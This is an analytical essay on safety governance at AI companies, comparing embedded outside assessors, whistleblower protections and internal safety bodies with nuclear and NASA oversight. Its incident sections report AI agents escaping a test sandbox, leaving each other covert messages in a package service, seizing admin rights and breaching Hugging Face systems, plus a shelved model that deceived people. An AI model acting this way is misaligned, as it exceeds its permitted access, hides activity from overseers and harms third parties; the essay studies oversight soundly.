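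It is hard to judge who is right. The three have an obvious interest in their version, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets or exposing itself to a lawsuit. But a neutral person could fairly easily check one point of disagreement. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say they were unfinished. Dated copies of the policies and the messages to METR would do much to settle this.

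The warning about a chilling effect applies whether or not Korbak broke a rule. Other employees saw OpenAI dismiss its main technical contact with an outside investigator and heard no specific reason, so a cautious person would conclude that talking to METR is risky. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders again have only the two conflicting accounts.

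*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. The Democrats probably have less leverage than the senators who wrote to Thiokol in 1986, because OpenAI depends far less on a single government customer than Thiokol did.

### Secrets and outside evaluators

Safety staff need to talk to outsiders for ordinary technical reasons. An outside evaluator investigating why a model broke into a server has to ask which logs are complete, what the model's instructions were and whether an odd result is a software bug. Only someone who knows the system can answer, often only over many informal conversations. If a lawyer had to approve every message, the investigation would take months.

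AI companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A description of a training method could save a competitor a year of work, and details of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. Some information belongs to customers. A safety researcher who decides alone what to share can do damage despite good intentions, and a company that could never dismiss someone for doing so would probably stop giving its safety staff access to secrets.

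But secrecy also lets a company hide its mistakes. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An employee who works with an outside evaluator weakens that control even when they follow every rule.

The law offers little help here because it protects only reports to particular recipients. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among them. A federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets confidentially to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation, but METR is neither. SB 53 would probably protect safety staff like Korbak if they warned their managers about a catastrophic risk, but they could still be fired for sending the same warning to METR.

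### Choosing the safeguards

Written disclosure rules are the easiest remedy to adopt, and they would have been the most useful one in Korbak's situation. A company could list what staff may send freely to a named evaluator, what they may send only with approval, and what they may never send. Suppose an evaluator asks at 6 p.m. for the logs of an escaped agent. Logs are on the free list, but these contain a customer's passwords, so the researcher removes the passwords, sends the rest and records having done so. If a request needs approval, someone outside the team under investigation should have to answer within a day.

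The rules should also treat a promptly reported mistake as a mistake, not as misconduct. If Wang's account is accurate, she did what a security department should want, and her colleagues may now hesitate to report an accidental click. Rules can be too strict as well as too vague. If a company's forbidden list covers everything interesting, the rules are clear but they end the cooperation.

Anonymous channels suit people who know of a problem but are not publicly involved in it, such as an engineer who sees a colleague delete a bad test result. Such a channel would have done little for Boisjoly, whose views everyone at Thiokol knew. In a small team, the content of a report often reveals who wrote it. Anonymous writers also can't easily respond when a manager says they have misunderstood the problem, so the channel should let investigators question them without learning who they are.

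If the board must approve a dismissal, directors can ask what the person had recently objected to. European banks already need this approval to remove their head of risk, but the rule doesn't protect more junior staff, who often find the problems. An AI company could extend the rule to everyone on its safety team and have a committee of independent directors decide. The directors would still hear mostly the managers' side, and they may share the managers' hopes for the product.

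An outside review is the strongest of these safeguards because the reviewer can see confidential evidence that neither the public nor the employee's colleagues can. The choice of reviewer matters. HBOS asked KPMG to investigate Paul Moore's dismissal, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so its findings convinced few of the bank's critics. The company and its safety staff would do better to agree on a retired judge or a similar person before any dispute arises. The reviewer could then publish a short conclusion on whether the company had a legitimate reason for its actions, without revealing the confidential evidence.

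A company can act quickly against someone who may be leaking its secrets even if the review takes weeks. It can cut off the person's access the same afternoon and keep paying them, then wait for the reviewer's report before deciding on dismissal. This would cost a few weeks' salary per case, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

Combining written rules with outside review therefore seems best, and SB 53 already requires the large companies to have an anonymous channel. These measures would miss treatment like Boisjoly's, since Thiokol never fired him. So the reviewer should also check what work objectors are doing six months and a year after they object, whom they meet, and whether other people now present their results.

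## Linking the function to outside inspectors and assessors

A review of a dismissal happens after the damage is done, but an outsider who is already on site can affect the dispute that led to the dismissal. Managers are less free to ignore their safety staff when someone they don't control may find out.

Suppose delaying a restart would cost a nuclear operator $10 million, and an internal assessor thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a fault that would cost $100 million. Restarting on schedule has an expected cost of $5 million, so a manager who cares only about money would overrule the assessor. If there is also a 20 percent chance that a government inspector reads the assessor's objection and the regulator closes the reactor for weeks, at a cost of $40 million, the expected cost rises to $13 million and waiting becomes cheaper. The possibility of outside review makes overruling the assessor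 more expensive, even though the assessor's argument is no better and the inspector may never read it.

Outsiders can also make an internal function worse. If frank memos may end up in an inspector's report, staff learn to raise concerns by phone instead, and the safety team loses the written record it needs. Internal assessors may also become passive and treat the inspector's findings as their own work plan. At a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, risk staff could spend a year working through the warnings without anyone looking for problems the supervisors had missed.

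### Resident inspectors

The NRC began stationing inspectors permanently at American reactors in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Most sites have at least two resident inspectors, who live nearby and work at the plant full time. They read the control room logs, sit in on meetings, watch tests and repairs, and follow up on entries in the plant's own fault-tracking system. The NRC publishes their findings and ranks them by importance for safety. A serious finding brings more inspections. The NRC can also order a shutdown, though an inspector can't do so alone.

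The regulation 10 CFR 50.70 requires a plant to give these inspectors a free office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

An internal assessor with an unresolved objection can walk to the NRC inspector's office without asking a manager, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. Even if the assessor doesn't go, the inspector may see the objection in the fault-tracking system. A manager who wants to overrule the objection therefore needs an answer that would also satisfy the NRC.

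Inspectors who spend years at the same plant may start to see it as its staff do, so the NRC limits their stay, normally to seven years. The limit did not help at Davis-Besse, where the resident inspectors knew about the clogged filters but, like the plant's engineers, did not work out what the clogging meant.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies feared that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them.

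INPO reviews each plant about every two years. A team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks on site, watching crews at work. Plant staff can't easily dismiss a reviewer who does the same job elsewhere. The team reports directly to the chief executive. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

A poor INPO grade costs a utility money, because the insurer that the utilities jointly own considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. A poor grade is embarrassing too, because INPO's president has discussed the grades at an annual conference of chief executives who run nuclear plants themselves.

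INPO does not publish its grades or reports on plants. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also means a bad grade embarrasses an executive only in front of other executives.

That was not enough at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized it for years with little effect on its owner, Philadelphia Electric. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO's president wrote to the company's directors that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's chairman and president soon left. By then the closed reactors were costing the company a great deal of money. Pressure from other executives seems to work best when a regulator backs it.

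In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had about seven automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2010 it went a whole year without one. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules in this period, and operators had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running.

AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. American utilities were mostly regional monopolies when they founded it, so an engineer on loan from another plant did not threaten their business. An AI company would be much more reluctant to let a competitor's researchers inspect its training runs.

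### The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside advisers to NASA, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. The panel reviews safety studies and operating plans "referred to it" and advises NASA's administrator on hazards.

As the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described it, the panel was only partly an outside body. Up to four of its nine members could come from NASA, and its staff were NASA employees. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for the agency's own safety program, was automatically a member. The panel was therefore unlikely to hear about a problem that NASA's safety staff had missed.

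The panel began reviewing the shuttle in 1971 and decided within a few years that reviewing management as a whole was more useful than reviewing safety alone. After the first flight, it studied the landing gear, tires, brakes, spare parts and booster rocket nozzles, but the commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joint. It did not blame the panel, since a small group with such a broad task can't find everything.

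The panel was better at general warnings. In April 2002 its departing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He was mainly concerned about postponed upgrades and aging facilities, not the foam that destroyed Columbia ten months later. After the accident, critics complained that the panel had too little influence, and all its members resigned. Congress kept the panel and later required it to report to Congress as well as to NASA. More recently, the panel criticized NASA for being slow to classify Starliner's thruster failures as a mishap.

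Part-time advisers can notice that an organization is underfunding safety, but they are unlikely to find a particular bad seal unless someone inside tells them where to look. No engineer seems to have told the panel about the O-rings.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers of AI models have usually had much less access than an NRC inspector. They often get days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026). Two organizations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

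These testers typically see a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't judge by sending questions to a model.

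An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its models, systems or staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to hosting such evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised them "employee-like access".

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how models behave. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model.

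| Assessor | Subject | Access | Length and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Internal workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |
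| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during the run, training and monitoring records | A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December; public report on released models only |

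*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the details of OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be very useful, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is closer to extra internal staff than to an inspector.

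Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The pilot's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Screening is reasonable, but a company could use it to keep out a tough assessor, so assessors should be free to publish any refusal.

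OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publicly report what OpenAI approved or refused. Disputes go to a contact person at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. This resembles INPO's letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors and is probably the best feature of the agreement.

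Transluce's right to publish is narrower. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about the models for which it most needs an assessor, since outsiders can't otherwise see them.

Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo Research can't find the logs, it can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo Research from publishing unverified claims as fact, but a resident inspector could check the logs directly.

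*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, provided there is a deadline, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, which a patch can't fix.

### Employee-like access

Many safety researchers think the pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive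 conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about Altman's pledge. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge. The pilot is still a big improvement on a few days of testing before release. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

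The restriction on conversations matters more to internal safety staff than the lack of Slack access, because an outsider can strengthen an internal objection only if they can hear it. A safety researcher whom OpenAI has not approved can't take a concern to Apollo Research in confidence, and even an approved one may hesitate, because OpenAI recently fired its main technical contact with METR. Nuclear assessors talk privately with the resident inspector as an ordinary part of their job.

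### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has hosted outside evaluators for longer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems.

A much larger one followed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October, to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and analyzed internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

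METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, which combines many test scores, showed improvement at 1.9 times the earlier pace, but this fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

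Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because competitors would want a description of what speeds up AI research. METR could at least state that Anthropic had made redactions and which kinds of evidence they affected. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

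METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic publicly is a good reason to trust its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone at Anthropic who had argued the same point internally could now cite METR.

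Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it, including criticism. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers expected different terms in future, which would be an improvement because a company is most tempted to use a veto when the findings are worst.

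### Moving from pilots to inspection

| | Who controls access | Time on site | Publication | Result of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The law | Permanent | Public reports | More inspections, fines, possible shutdown |
| INPO | Condition of membership | About two weeks every two years | Confidential | Lower grade, higher premiums, pressure from other executives |
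| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | The law and NASA | Occasional visits | Public reports | Publicity, questions from Congress |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | Weeks to months | Public reports with redactions | Publicity, attention from a board committee |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Eleven weeks | Public report with heavy redactions | Publicity |

The AI pilots already improve on some of the older arrangements. Their assessors publish more than INPO does and spend far longer on one subject than the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could. But an AI company can let an agreement expire after an unfavorable report, and no insurer or regulator has to respond to the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions.

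In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlines legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. Embedded assessors would then be much more like NRC inspectors, because a company could no longer send them away and would risk a government order if it ignored them. The law would also have to settle who selects the evaluators, because the labs could choose agreeable ones if the decision were left to them.

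*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much such an examination proves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. This was roughly the best existing practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all advanced AI. The second level, which the paper wants leading developers to reach soon, requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a judgment of the company as a whole. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

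The new pilots seem to fall between the first two levels. They involve deeper access than the baseline, but each covers a narrow subject and the company still controls much of the evidence. A label of this kind would be useful because "independent experts examined the model" can describe anything from three days of questions to three months on site.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. A report on a December model may be badly out of date by March. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would let companies redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, once the arrangements mature, to the government.

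A company could strengthen its internal safety staff by letting outside assessors see every objection that managers overruled. OpenAI has already agreed to show Transluce safety case documents. If these include reports of the objections, Transluce can check how the training team answered each one. The assessors should also meet the head of safety regularly without other managers present, and any employee should be able to speak to the assessors in confidence. OpenAI could still require the assessors to have proof before publishing what they heard.

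## Judging the safety bodies of AI companies

An outside assessor who finds a problem still needs someone inside the company who can act on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules on who that is. The rules differ a good deal, but at all three the initial decision belongs to executives who also want to finish and release the model.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's main internal safety body is the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The framework does not name the members.

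Before a release, the group can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or the designee then decides, and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This is a weaker power to advise than in the nuclear industry, where a manager who needs concurrence must at least wait for the assessor's statement. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is good advice for getting managers to listen, but an odd instruction for people who may have to recommend stopping.

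The group has more control over classification. It approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm and decides whether the framework covers unclear cases. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to have similar control over what counted as an anomaly.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the executives and can review their decisions and demand reports. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since 2024, when its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. It now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee therefore has real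 power to stop a release, and its members don't work for the chief executive. But they are part-time directors who depend on executives to tell them when to use that power.

The framework's one firm rule for training is that OpenAI must halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level in a dangerous ability, such as cyberattack, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself and can do so after the model has reached that level. It may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly, stay more cautious than the competitor and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

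### Anthropic

Anthropic gives one person much more formal power. Its Responsible Scaling Policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company carries it out. In the May 2025 version, the chief executive and this officer decide together whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, so the officer must agree to the decision rather than only advise on it. They must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

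In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. No bank's risk officer before 2008 had a better claim to the chief executive's attention. But a chief science officer is also part of line management, because research produces the models that the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge. Kaplan's position therefore avoids the problem Antoncic had at Lehman but has the same flaw as the arrangement at Marshall, where safety staff reported to the director responsible for the hardware.

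The trust is further from daily decisions. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board. They have included Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust can't stop a training run itself, but it can choose directors who would. This power is useful against a chief executive who repeatedly ignores warnings, but too slow for a dispute about next week's release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

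According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but rolled this promise back in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued.

This is a serious argument, and OpenAI has since made a similar one for shared checks. But the change also affects the safety officer's position inside the company. With an agreed trigger, the officer only has to show that the model has reached it, whereas without one, the officer has to persuade colleagues, when they least want to hear it, that the pause is worth falling behind for.

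### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind divides its safety work among several councils. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, jointly lead the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads an AGI Safety Council that deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. Google also has a Trust and Compliance Council.

The company's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. When a model gets close to one, staff write a response plan for approval by the appropriate governance bodies. The February 2025 version lists all three councils as examples but doesn't specify which of them must approve the plan. A revision that September extended safety case reviews beyond releases to some large-scale internal uses.

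The framework doesn't make clear which council could refuse a plan, or what happens if two of them disagree. If any of the three can approve a plan, a manager can take it to the one most likely to approve it, and an engineer who objects can't tell which one could stop it. Google's size may help, since it has long experience of compliance and audit, but it also puts more layers between a DeepMind researcher and the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

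### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the three lines model. All three companies have signed it. The code is voluntary, but signing is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a company should assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

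| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or similar executive |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit, with outside reviewers where appropriate |

Under the code, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development. A chief science officer would therefore be a poor choice for this role, though Anthropic could satisfy the code by giving the role to someone else. Companies are also expected to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to let employees challenge decisions about risk.

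A company can meet some of these requirements without much substance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. The subsidiary's directors might be able to block a release in Europe, but it is hard to imagine them stopping a training run in the United States. Major changes to the framework go to them and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", a weaker power than approval.

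California's SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and they must publish any important change to it, with reasons, within 30 days. The law doesn't require a safety officer, an independent committee or anyone with the power to stop a model. A company could comply with a purely advisory group as long as it described the group accurately. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies of this size, so the protection for employees who report that a company has broken its framework probably matters more.

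### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's arrangements faced a serious challenge in July 2026, when its models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that the models rarely gave up. Instead, they looked for the answers elsewhere.

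The warning signs started two months earlier, in May, when AI agents began leaving one another notes during training. They left them in Artifactory, a service meant only to supply them with software packages. By May 26 they had used it to reach the internet. Around then an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom the team told.

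On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff who responded worked out that the agents came from an ExploitGym test and were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

The agents had already gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and on July 4 they overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders who handled this outage did not know about the message board, although other staff had described it eight days earlier. The day after the restart, agents found another way out. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of the machines or processes that handled Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI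 noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19.

The June decision is understandable but hard to defend. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so network scanning may have looked normal, as the rust on the filters did at Davis-Besse. But the staff had also found that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them. Under a normal burden of proof, the test should have stopped until somebody could explain why this was safe.

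OpenAI's automatic monitors, which read the written reasoning of its models, did not cover these tests. OpenAI has since expanded the monitors, and estimates that the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have been useful, but people had spotted the problem two weeks before the break-in, so the failure in escalation was worse than the gap in monitoring.

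The formal safety bodies seem to have become involved late. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the investigation and receiving regular briefings. It planned to review the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Neither body appears in the published account of May and June. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, while the advisory group's work centers on decisions about deployment. So the people best placed to prevent the incident were a few on-call staff, who had no clear rule on when to stop a test.

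OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its best new rule is that staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, the staff who responded on June 27 would have had to justify letting the test continue, if the system had given the alert top priority.

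### The August and September pauses

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

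Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as pausing development, because Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an earlier unreleased model that OpenAI had paused after it escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. The August pause was still the first known test of the framework's rule on Critical models.

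The rule worked in part. OpenAI stopped valuable work before it was certain that Astra was Critical, and confirmed the rating only on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. But some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security. In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after it began to suspect that Astra was Critical. This was a bad time to set a standard, because the company was deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed while it had one waiting.

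It isn't clear who proposed the pause. OpenAI named nobody in its announcement, and under the framework the decision was up to Altman or someone he designated. The executives who explained it to reporters came from research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research. Their support is encouraging, because a pause is easier to enforce when researchers believe in it. But it also makes it hard to tell whether the safety staff changed anyone's mind.

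OpenAI said the costs to its research were great but gave no dollar figure. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Many Astra experiments stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

Anthropic took a different view that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company had just published a 186-page report arguing that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during tests, after staff gave them internet access by mistake. Neither company's choice proves that its safety staff are stronger than the other's. A pause may mean that safety staff won an argument, or that earlier safeguards were so poor that nobody could deny the problem.

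OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models until October 1. The August safeguards had evidently left a gap, but the company reacted much better than in the spring, when work continued for weeks after agents reached the internet.

Since then, as OpenAI explained in November, frontier training has run without live internet access. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is more important, because a fast switch would have made no difference on June 27, when the people on duty had decided not to use one.

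### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. In a disputed report, the Financial Times said that the team had been broken up and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work. The breakup would have come within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. In the statement that Constantin quotes, the company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

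The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest, since both describe separate leaders for separate dangers. Specialists may well do better work this way, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The risk is that nobody puts their assessments together, which is the problem that led banks to create chief risk officers. A model with moderate hacking skill and a moderate ability to improve itself could be very dangerous even if neither specialist would stop it based on their own assessment. At OpenAI, Jain seems to be responsible for combining the assessments, so it matters a lot how much time and staff Jain has for it.

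No public record shows who objected to the change, if anyone did, or who approved it. Any harm from it is also hard to measure, though OpenAI lost experienced people around the same time. Axios lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, among several recent departures. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, lets the heads of safety systems and of preparedness propose changes to the framework. Within three months, one of those two had left and the status of the other's team was in dispute. A company that reorganizes this often should check each time that someone still holds each role named in its written procedures.

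### The shelved model and the stage reviews

The best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can change a decision came in late September, when Reuters reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

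In this case, a product with a planned release month failed a safety test and did not come out. The head of safety gave the reason in public, which makes it harder to describe the delay later as a marketing decision. It is unclear whether Jain made the decision, recommended it or only announced it. The model's faults may also have made it a worse product, since customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions. The safety function would face a harder test if only the safety staff distrusted a model that customers would love.

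OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it probably lost several weeks of sales and the work that went into the shelved version. That is a serious loss in a close race, but a large company can absorb it. The short gap could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, or that it adjusted the model until it passed the tests. An outside assessor could help settle this by testing both versions on tasks the developers had not seen.

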